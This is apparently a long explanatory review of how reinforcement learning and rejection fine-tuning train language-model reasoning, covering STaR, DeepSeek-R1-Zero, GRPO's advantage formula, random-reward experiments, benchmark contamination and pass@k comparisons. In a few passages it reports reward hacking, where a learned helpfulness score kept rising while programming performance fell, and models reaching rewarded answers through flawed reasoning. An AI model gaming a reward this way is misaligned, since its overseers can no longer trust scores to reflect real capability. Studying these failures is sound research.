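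Training a model on the responses it rates highly helps only if those responses tend to be good. Huang and colleagues tested seven models on six tasks, drawing 50 responses to each question and keeping the one the model gave the highest probability. This often worked better than choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on responses selected this way also improved several of the models.

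The cost depends on *coverage*, which measures how much probability the base model already gives to its best response, y*. Huang and colleagues define a coefficient,

C = average over prompts of 1 / p(y* | x),

and prove that in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to C. If the best response has a probability of 1% on every prompt, C is 100. At one in a million, C is a million. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) takes coverage to be what pretraining contributes to later stages of training, though it adds that a measure based only on predicted probabilities may be too conservative. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) connects sharpening with RL and with power sampling, a way of drawing likelier responses from a base model without training it.

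STaR and its successors differ from this theory because they use an answer key from outside the model. If a model's most probable response is wrong, sharpening by its own probabilities reinforces the error, but an answer key can promote a correct response to which the model gave low probability. The key adds only about one bit of information per attempt, and the model must still write the correct response at least once. However, Huang and colleagues show that RL can sometimes do without this coverage by deliberately exploring unlikely responses.

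### Attempts that never succeed

Filtering can only keep answers the model has already written. Zelikman and colleagues could not get STaR started with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. On GSM8K, more than 70% of the training questions contributed nothing to the final model, and hints made only 0.5% usable. Some developers deliberately exclude such problems. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), which trains models for robots and other physical agents, samples several answers to each problem and leaves out the problems the model never gets right.

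However, this limit applies to each round, and a model can get past it over several. At first, GPT-J solved fewer than 1% of two-digit additions and almost none of the longer ones. Without hints, it generally learned to add numbers of a given length only after it had become good at adding numbers one digit shorter. With hints, it learned several lengths at once, and after 16 rounds it solved 89.5% of additions with up to five digits. In a further experiment, the model solved many nine- and ten-digit additions without having trained on any that long. Practice on short additions had made correct attempts at long ones common, though people had shown the model how to carry digits in the initial examples.

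### Right answers from wrong reasoning

The filter checks only the final answer, so a bad rationale that reaches the right answer goes into the training data. In one CommonsenseQA question, Billy buys a coffee while waiting for his wife to arrive from France. A model trained with hints wrote that people wait for flights at airports, and that the answer was therefore "train station", which was the official answer.

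Multiple-choice questions make this worse because a guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts increased the number of lucky answers, and in the addition task the model's working became nonsense. Yuan and colleagues sampled varied attempts successfully, but their problems had numerical answers, and their program also checked the arithmetic. Singh and colleagues avoided hints because hints produced many more correct answers with incorrect reasoning.

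Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. *FAPO* (2025) found that the proportion of flawed solutions with right answers stayed at around 30% during RL, while accuracy rose. These solutions helped the model improve early in training, but rewarding them later held it back. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes cases where a model jumps to a correct result through a step that human readers cannot follow.

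On some tasks, a model can learn well even when much of the reasoning it trains on is wrong. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) trained a model to decide whether two numbers in company reports referred to the same fact, a task that always follows the same four steps. Corrupting 25% of the human-written rationales hardly affected performance after RL, as long as the steps stayed the same. But a mistake the model makes consistently is more dangerous than random corruption, because it recurs throughout the training data and the model learns it as a procedure.

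### What a record of the training would contain

In a ReST-EM run on MATH, people supply 7,500 problems with their answers and a few worked examples. The model writes 240,000 solutions in each round, and training uses at most 75,000 of them. Because every round restarts from the base model, the solutions selected in the final round are the only text the final model has learned from since pretraining.

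The solutions kept for training are easier to list than a program's games against itself, because they are ordinary text that anyone can search. But a reader who searches them for an algebraic trick the model uses would find only earlier attempts by the same model. Tracing the trick back through the previous rounds leads to the base model's probabilities, and from there to no particular document. A less detailed inventory would not even show that the model wrote the solutions. The entry "MATH, 7,500 training problems" describes a model trained on the human solutions just as well as one trained on its own, and Singh and colleagues showed that the two perform differently.

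### Rejection fine-tuning in 2025 and 2026

Developers now use the method widely, often as one stage among several. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) calls it standard for training agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Its main drawback is that most attempts at a hard task fail, and the filter discards them along with any good work they contain. Slinko and colleagues had a second model mark the faulty steps in failed attempts at fixing software bugs, then trained on the remaining steps. This raised the share of bugs fixed by 3.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for ordinary rejection fine-tuning.

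The benefit also depends on the model. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) removed the rejection-sampling stage from a longer training process for chemistry. An 8-billion-parameter model's score fell from 42.8% to 37.1%, while a 27-billion-parameter model's score of nearly 80% fell by less than a point.

Some versions of this training differ only slightly from RL. *WHALE* (2026) repeatedly samples from a recent copy of the model and trains on the accepted attempts. Researchers have compared such methods directly with RL in controlled experiments.

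Many developers also apply the filter to another model's attempts. *Marathoner* (2026) had the open-weight model Kimi K3 attempt 53,000 tasks in three software environments. It kept the 40,820 successful attempts, roughly a quarter of all attempts, and trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, on them. A complete list of the smaller model's training text would include those attempts, but not the documents and rewards that had taught Kimi K3 to produce them.

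*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) places rejection fine-tuning between two stages of RL. After the first stage, the model wrote four solutions to each question in a large set, and the developers kept about a million examples that had correct answers and passed two other filters. They then trained the original model from before RL on those examples, so it learned by imitation a way of reasoning that the RL-trained model had developed through rewards.

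## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: reasoning trained by checking final answers

With full RL, unlike STaR, a model also learns from its wrong attempts. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek applied full RL to a large base model without giving it solutions to imitate. The model attempted tens of thousands of questions, a program checked the final answers, and training used only the scores. The result, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, became very good at competition mathematics and began to write long solutions in which it stopped, checked its work and tried again. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), a revised account, appeared in *Nature* that September.

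DeepSeek said the model's self-correction emerged during RL. Other researchers have since found self-correction in models trained without RL, and that some models' test scores rise even when the rewards are random. Both results affect how much of the improvement can be attributed to the rewards.

### The questions and the checker

DeepSeek pretrained the 671-billion-parameter base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Developers normally fine-tune such a model on solutions written by people before RL. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) skipped that step in *DeepSeek-R1*, partly because human solutions often leave out reflection and checking.

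DeepSeek's training data for reasoning included 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic problems and at least 17,000 programming tasks. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because a program cannot easily check them. It prompted the model to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of markers, but gave no advice on how to reason.

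The reward had two parts. The accuracy reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer, or if a program passed its tests, and 0 otherwise. The format reward was for using the markers correctly. Neither part depended on whether the reasoning was sound, so a lucky guess could earn the full accuracy reward, just as lucky guesses were rewarded in STaR.

To limit reward hacking, DeepSeek avoided using another neural network to judge answers. It later encountered reward hacking when it used a learned score for helpfulness. The score kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

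The RL run took about 198 hours on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek puts its cost at $202,000, not including pretraining the base model.

### How GRPO turns scores into probabilities

For each question q, GRPO samples a group of G rollouts, o₁ to o_G, from the current model. R1-Zero's groups had 16. The checker gives rollout i a reward rᵢ, and GRPO converts the reward into an *advantage*, which measures how the rollout compares with the rest of its group:

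Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

Training then adjusts the weights to increase

J = E[ (1/G) Σᵢ ( min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − β D_KL ) ].

E is an average over questions and groups. The ratio ρᵢ is the probability of rollout i under the new weights, divided by its probability under the weights that generated it, so the ratio starts at 1. The clip function holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the model. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and β sets how heavily the objective penalizes that drift. DeepSeek occasionally replaced the reference copy with a newer one.

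If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct rollout has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each incorrect one has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58. Before rounding, the eight advantages sum to zero.

Every token in a rollout is assigned the rollout's advantage. Training therefore makes each token in the two correct rollouts more likely in its context and each token in the six incorrect ones less likely, with about a third of the weight on each incorrect token. If ε is 0.2, training stops raising a correct rollout's probability once it is 20% higher than when the model generated the rollout, and stops lowering an incorrect rollout's probability once it has fallen by 20%.

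This assigns credit crudely, because a blunder in a correct rollout becomes more likely and a clever step in an incorrect one becomes less likely. But these errors tend to average out over many groups. Suppose both correct rollouts and one of the six incorrect ones substitute the answer back into the equation. Ignoring differences in context, the pushes on that step add up to 2 × 1.73 − 0.58, or about +2.9, compared with zero for a step that appears in all eight rollouts. In this way, the model can learn to check its answers without anyone labelling that as good practice.

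An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, often as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partial solution. This prediction is hard when the model may later revise what it has written. GRPO needs no such network because the other rollouts in the group provide the baseline.

Dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of giving extra weight to questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, as Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. If only one of eight rollouts is correct, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct rollout when half the group is correct.

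They found a more serious bias in versions of GRPO that also divide by the length of the rollout. Each token in an incorrect 1,000-token rollout receives ten times the penalty of a token in an incorrect 10,000-token rollout, so the model learns to make its wrong answers long.

### What changed during training

The 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) has 30 problems for strong secondary-school students. According to Guo and colleagues, the model's share of correct attempts rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from many attempts at each problem raised this to 86.7%. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed 2 to 3% of the time before being trained on a task. The starting figure here was well above that, so the base model was already producing plenty of correct answers to reinforce.

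On the MATH dataset, accuracy on the easier problems levelled off early, while accuracy on the hardest problems rose from about 55% to about 90%.

DeepSeek-V3 makes a useful comparison. It started from the same base model, but DeepSeek trained it in the conventional way, on human examples first.

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek-V3 | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics | 39.2% | 77.9% |
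| CNMO 2024 | Chinese competition mathematics | 43.2% | 88.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 59.1% | 75.8% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 24.9% | 30.3% |
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | 86.1% | 46.6% |

R1-Zero is far ahead on tasks where a checker could grade the answers. It is only slightly ahead at recalling obscure facts, as we would expect if rewards mostly teach procedures. It is much worse at following instructions, because DeepSeek never trained it to follow them.

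R1-Zero's responses also grew steadily longer, probably in part because the model was learning to think harder. Liu and colleagues trained a small model with GRPO and with a corrected version that removes both biases. Responses grew longer with either method while the rewards were rising. With ordinary GRPO, they kept growing once the rewards were rising more slowly, while the corrected version limited their length and made incorrect answers much shorter. The formula that DeepSeek published for R1-Zero does not divide by length, so it's unclear how much of R1-Zero's growth came from the bias from dividing by length.

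DeepSeek counted ten words that suggest reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

Guo and colleagues show one solution from partway through training in which the model stops in the middle of an algebra problem, writes of an "aha moment" and goes back over its steps. The phrase became the popular name for self-correction in reasoning models.

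The model's other conspicuous habit was mixing Chinese and English in one solution, which nobody had asked it to do. Most of the pretraining text was in those two languages, and the accuracy reward didn't depend on which one the model used. In a later test on a smaller model, the mixing got worse as RL went on, until DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language. With that reward, the model did equally well in mathematics and slightly worse in programming.

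DeepSeek trained its released chatbot, DeepSeek-R1, differently. It fine-tuned the base model on R1-Zero solutions that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first-person style, then alternated between RL and further fine-tuning. The fine-tuning at first cut the AIME score to 59.0%, but the finished R1 reached 79.8%. DeepSeek warns that R1's vivid way of reasoning mainly reflects the company's engineering choices, so R1-Zero is better evidence of what rewards alone produced.

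### Self-correction before any RL

Liu and colleagues gave 500 MATH questions to six base models, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, and looked for self-correction using a keyword search and a second language model. They found signs of it in nearly all of the models. In a question about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another solution, it wrote "Aha!" before trying a new mathematical identity. RL therefore turned self-correction from an occasional behaviour in the base model into a frequent one in R1-Zero, which researchers call *elicitation*.

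The base model probably picked up the behaviour from its pretraining text. DeepSeek says this text contained a lot of mathematical and programming material, and so a significant amount of written reasoning. The company used only web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include text from other AI models. But some of the web pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models, which an inventory entry reading "web pages" would not show. DeepSeek believes that pretraining enabled the model to produce plausible solutions and that RL then picked out the good ones.

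More self-correction does not necessarily mean better answers. R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but Liu and colleagues found that its responses with reflection were not reliably more accurate than those without.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer. They cut the reasoning off at successive points and measured how probable the model's final answer was at each. If the answer is as probable after the first few words as at the end, the rest of the reasoning made little difference. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from Alibaba, on 40 kinds of puzzle, and the importance of the reasoning fell on 19 of them. On puzzles where the reasoning ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a model trained to answer directly did about as well.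 The importance of the reasoning rose reliably only where RL had improved accuracy by more than 50 percentage points.

Those are small models and fairly easy puzzles, and R1-Zero gained more than 60 points on AIME, so its reasoning probably did matter there. Still, words like "wait" and "check" in a solution are weak evidence that the model checked anything.

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for elicitation inside the network. They traced which attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, were active when a small mathematics model worked on a problem. Fine-tuning on written solutions activated many new heads, most of which stayed active. GRPO activated relatively few, and many of these became inactive again as the rewards rose and fell, leaving a small set. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mostly makes better use of existing pathways.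 Their evidence that these heads matter is weaker. Halving the output of one group of heads cut the model's AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, but on a 30-problem test that is a drop from four correct answers to one.

### How the prompt changes the apparent gain

Researchers without DeepSeek's resources mostly repeated the experiment on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which are small, free to download and unusually good at mathematics. This choice caused problems because the models are very sensitive to the *template*, the fixed wording around each question.

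Liu and colleagues found that, before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 7.9% on five mathematics benchmarks with DeepSeek's template, 24.2% with Alibaba's and 33.1% with the bare question. They suspect that Alibaba had pretrained it on questions joined directly to their answers, and that any extra wording therefore lowered its accuracy. After RL, the model reached about 40% with each of the three prompts. RL therefore added about 32 points with DeepSeek's template but about 7 with the bare question. Much of the larger gain reversed the drop in accuracy that the template had caused.

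They also trained the model only on easy primary-school problems, which nearly doubled its accuracy on the much harder benchmarks when they used Alibaba's template. Primary-school problems cannot have taught it competition mathematics, so the rewards must have strengthened methods it already had.

### Random and wrong rewards

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues assigned rewards essentially at random instead of checking answers. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 points on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment and also tried rewarding the model for matching a particular wrong answer. Accuracy rose noticeably with both kinds of reward.

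Clipping may be one reason why the updates from random rewards don't cancel out, even though a good solution is as likely to receive a negative advantage as a positive one. Once a token's probability has risen past the upper limit, GRPO ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies updates that would lower it. Below the lower limit, the reverse is true. Random updates therefore tend to move a token that has passed either limit back towards its old probability.

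For a token that is already very likely, this mechanism corrects the probability upward but not downward. Wu and colleagues give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. With ε at 0.2, its upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the downward correction never happens. Its lower limit is 0.68, where the upward correction works normally, so the token's probability rises on average. A token at 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6, both within reach, and its probability rises little or not at all. Random rewards can therefore make a model's already likely outputs more likely, much as sharpening does without any checker.

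Researchers disagree about whether this effect is strong enough to explain the gains. Shao and colleagues thought that clipping strengthened Qwen's existing tendency to reason in a code-like style. Another group, whose work is also covered in *Checking the Checkers*, calculated that the clipping bias is too small to provide a learning signal, and attributes the gains to how strong the model already is. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its probability among possible tokens.

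### Test questions in the pretraining data

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on the test problems. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of the shortened problems. The figures for Meta's Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and solved it correctly.

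Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the truncated questions from LiveMathBench, a set of problems released after the model. This is strong evidence of *contamination*, meaning that the training data contained test questions. Wu and colleagues think the most likely source is the web text used for pretraining, since some public code repositories store benchmark problems with their solutions.

A complete inventory of training documents could solve the problem of contamination, because anyone could search it for the test questions. A list of named datasets is much less useful, because a copy of a problem can be on any web page, covered by an entry that names no dataset. *Exploration vs Exploitation* relies on such a list when it argues that its own training problems do not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's data because none of the datasets they came from appear among the sources Alibaba listed.

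If the model had already memorised the answers, it is unclear why it got so many questions wrong before training, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) points out. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model was likely to produce the right answers but not in the required format, so its score jumped once it learned the format. This fits the results of Liu and colleagues, who found that the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% on MATH-500 with Alibaba's prompt template and 69.0% without a template.

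To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates long arithmetic expressions at random. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of these and tested it on 300 others. Exact answers ran to many decimal places, so the correct reward gave partial credit for close answers. With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the original model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined the model's performance.

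Wu and colleagues conclude from this that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards, but the experiment supports them less firmly than they claim. By their own account, random rewards reinforce tokens that are already very likely, and the typical token in their longer arithmetic problems had a probability of about 0.5. Random rewards would therefore have done little there even if contamination played no part in the gains on MATH-500. A well-practised method can also make the right tokens likely without any memorised answer. Better evidence for contamination comes from AIME 2025, a newer and probably less contaminated test of competition mathematics, where *Checking the Checkers* reports that the gains from random rewards largely vanished. The paper still treats the explanation as an open question because the competing studies used different prompts,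 models and clipping settings.

### Results on other models

Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, and sometimes made them worse. Such rewards can still change models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained a version of OLMo2 on meaningless strings of random tokens, with random rewards. Adding an instruction to solve a mathematics problem sharply changed the model's final accuracy. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The rewards and strings carried no information about mathematics, so the difference must have come from the instruction and how the model already responded to it.

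Correct rewards helped every model family, but by very different amounts. On the random arithmetic, Llama3.1-8B improved with correct rewards but, unlike Qwen, never beat the best of its own 16 untrained attempts. Liu and colleagues found that RL barely improved Llama-3.2-3B on their mathematics benchmarks. They then pretrained it further on mathematical web text, and in another version also on questions joined to their answers. The same RL then produced much larger gains. For this model, at least, the gains from RL depended largely on the pretraining documents.

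A base model's behavior also seems to persist through RL. In Yu and colleagues' puzzles, the reasoning tended to matter after RL on the same tasks where it had mattered before. Fine-tuning the model first on a small set of good worked solutions made the reasoning matter more, and RL then increased its importance further.

These doubts apply less to R1-Zero than to the small Qwen models, because its rewards were correct and DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of its data. DeepSeek deleted any pretraining text that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question or solution, which removed about six million texts in mathematics alone. It also took its mathematics training questions from competitions held before 2023. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* notes that this filter misses paraphrased questions, so tests released before 2024 may still be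 contaminated. The Chinese olympiad, CNMO 2024, took place after the base model's data ended in July 2024, so R1-Zero's score of 88.1%, about twice that of DeepSeek-V3, cannot have come from memorised answers.

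## Comparing a base model with its reward-trained version

R1-Zero cannot have memorised the answers to an olympiad held after its training data ended, but its base model might have been able to solve the same problems given enough tries. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this possibility more generally by giving base models and their RL-trained versions hundreds of attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models were well ahead on the first attempt, but with more attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

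### Hundreds of attempts per problem

For mathematics, Yue and colleagues mostly tested models that other researchers had trained. These were Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B. All were trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH questions and rewarded only for correct answers. The base and reward-trained versions of each model received the same prompt, without worked examples.

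Estimating pass@k from exactly k attempts is noisy. The researchers therefore drew a larger number of attempts, n, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated the chance that a random selection of k would include at least one of them:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 8 attempts, 2 of them correct, pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79.

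The base models usually caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, one RL-trained model started nearly 30 points ahead of its base model and still lost the lead. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures showed a similar pattern.

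The RL-trained models also solved few problems that their base models never did. The 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a block of about 50 programming problems, the RL-trained version of another model solved one problem that its base model never solved, and failed to solve four that its base model did.

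To see how this develops during training, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| GRPO training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, while narrowing the range of problems it can solve. The evidence for narrowing is weaker than the evidence that RL fails to widen the range. Most of the improvement in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, during which pass@256 hardly changed. They also compared six RL algorithms, three of which left pass@256 on these problems level with or slightly above the base model's.

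A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on solutions written by R1 did better, beating its base model at every number of attempts. Training on a stronger model's solutions can apparently add ways of reasoning that RL on the smaller model does not produce.

Yue and colleagues also checked whether the base model would plausibly have written the RL-trained model's solutions. They measured *perplexity*, exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token)), which is low when a model assigns high probabilities, on average, to the T tokens of a text. Under the base model, the RL-trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own solutions. This test covered only two problems, and an average can hide a rare but decisive step. A single token with a probability of one in 10,000 raises the perplexity of a 1,000-token solution by less than 1%.

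In a later talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Yue and colleagues reported the same result from a preliminary test on Magistral-medium, a much stronger model from Mistral. They also stated their conclusion more cautiously, saying that current RL in the open-source community "may not yet" discover new strategies the way AlphaGo did.

### Learning only from what the model samples

One reason to expect this result is that the RL methods in these experiments learn only from the model's own rollouts, so they have nothing to reinforce when every rollout fails. As *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out, the problems that most need new reasoning therefore provide no reward to learn from.

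AlphaZero learned by starting from random play, but RL for language models has to start from a pretrained model. Yue and colleagues describe this starting point as both a help and a limitation. Pretraining makes correct answers common enough to reward, but it also keeps the model's attempts close to what it learned from text. Attempts that stray far from this are mostly nonsense, and RL makes them even rarer.

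The phrase "never samples" is the weak point. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash* that a language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so every finite solution has some chance of appearing. Failing to find a solution therefore shows only that it is rare. If a model fails n times in a row, its true success rate is probably below 3/n, because a model with a success rate of 3/n would fail all n times in only about 5% of such tests. After 1,024 failures, the success rate could still be about 0.3%.

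RL can make use of success rates this low. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts. A group of 16 rollouts has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, but a long training run may revisit the problem many times. If one rollout is correct and the other 15 fail, GRPO gives the correct one a large advantage, about +3.9.

A model can also improve on a problem without ever solving it in training, by practising the steps on easier problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give the example of a problem with five steps, each of which the model gets right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, the model solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024). If RL raises the success rate on each step to 70%, it solves the whole problem about one time in six (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168).

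Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, and they treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails to solve it 128 times in a row. Yue and colleagues would call the same change more efficient sampling, since the base model could have found the solution with more attempts. So much of the dispute is about how many attempts should count. Yue and colleagues accept that even random typing would solve everything given an astronomically large number of attempts, and they argue that 128 or 1,024 is a realistic limit.

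One success in 400 attempts doesn't help a user much if they can't tell which answer is right. A programmer with a good set of tests can run all 400 attempts and keep the one that passes, but a student with an unsolved mathematics problem usually has no way to identify the correct answer.

### ProRL and longer training

The models in these experiments may have had too little RL. That was the argument behind ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning", 2025), a training method from researchers at Nvidia. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that the ProRL team suspected earlier experiments had often used a single subject, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had really begun to explore.

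ProRL trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a form of GRPO modified to keep the model's attempts varied over a long run, which ordinary RL tends not to do. For example, ProRL periodically replaces the reference copy that limits how far the model can drift.

Wu and colleagues, four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, tested the resulting models on mathematics, science, programming, factual questions and puzzles. They gave each model between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the test. The second version of ProRL solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. Both models solved another 2,388 questions, and neither solved the remaining 793.

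The effect varied widely between tasks. On a hard graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL got 96% of questions right on the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model, but both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts. On three other kinds of puzzle, ProRL still led at the largest number of attempts tested. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, ProRL led by 28% to 4% on the first attempt, but its starting model overtook it, solving 40% of the questions after 1,024 attempts compared with ProRL's 30%.

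Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics. This somewhat supports the idea that RL adds more in areas where the starting model has had less practice. But ProRL started with a model that had already learned to imitate solutions from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with RL, rather than with an ordinary base model. The comparison therefore leaves out whatever the starting model gained from DeepSeek-R1.

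More training did not reliably help either. Wu and colleagues followed another 1.5-billion-parameter model through 300 steps of RL. At step 30, the model solved 13 olympiad problems that it had not solved before RL, but no longer solved 22 that it had. By step 300, it had gained 5 problems and lost 61 compared with the model before RL.

Another experiment compared training Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate the written solutions in a mathematics dataset with training it by RL on the same dataset. On the first attempt at Minerva questions, the RL-trained model solved 40.8% and the model trained on written solutions solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the RL-trained model solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9% for the model trained on written solutions and 63.2% for the base model. At least in this experiment, training on written solutions widened the range of questions the model could solve, while RL made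 it more reliable.

### Lucky guesses

A model given many attempts can also reach the right answer by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so picking at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the right one within 1,024 attempts. Guessing probably helps base models more than their reward-trained versions, because base models' answers vary more. Wu and colleagues found that RL made final answers less varied in every comparison they ran.

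Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection and read the solutions to the problems their models found hardest. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 problems with accuracy below 5%, and it gave at least one valid solution to 24 of them. On AIME 2024, they found a valid solution for five of six such problems, leaving out one unclear case. The RL-trained model had valid solutions for 23 of 25 problems on GSM8K and four of six on AIME 2024.

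These checks were small, and one of the base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct contains two mistakes. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four items on a list. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then works out 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. It subtracts one number from the other, so the two errors of 100 cancel and it reaches the right answer, 73. The method is sound, but a strict marker would not accept the solution.

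Wen and colleagues propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of it trained with RL. There were too many solutions for people to read, so they had each one checked several times by a smaller model trained to imitate a later version of DeepSeek-R1.

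The base model caught up by the ordinary measure, but the RL-trained model stayed clearly ahead by the stricter one on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because those problems came out after the base model's training data ended. The difference was smaller on two easier sets of problems, and RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain why rewards for answers can improve reasoning that nobody checks. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to a right answer, β the chance that faulty reasoning does, and p the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups of rollouts, GRPO's average advantages are

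sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ
faulty reasoning: −p(α − β)/σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and p is 0.3, these come to about +1.0 and −0.4. Sound reasoning therefore becomes more common as long as it reaches the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Where a consistent mistake happens to give right answers, α may not exceed β, and RL can then reinforce the mistake.

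The stricter measure relies on a model to check the reasoning, and that model can make mistakes. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts by hand and found them fairly reliable. But the checker was trained on an RL-trained model's solutions, so it may rate reasoning written out in that style higher than the base model's sketchier working. A lead at 1,024 attempts also doesn't show that the base model would never catch up with more attempts.

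Yue and colleagues found that base models caught up with their reward-trained versions in programming too. Guessing is a poor explanation for this, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Wen and colleagues point to a different model, AceReason-Nemotron, whose developers reported a lasting lead over its base model on newer programming problems. So lucky guesses explain some of the base models' success in mathematics, but not all of the results.

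### Borrowing tokens from the RL-trained model

Pass@k compares what two models can solve, but it does not show how RL changed the way a model writes. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026), Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the improvement from RL without training the base model, by altering its output during generation.

The researchers trained a copy of Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They gave both models the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. RL raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the researchers measured how much of this 9.3-point gain each alteration recovered.

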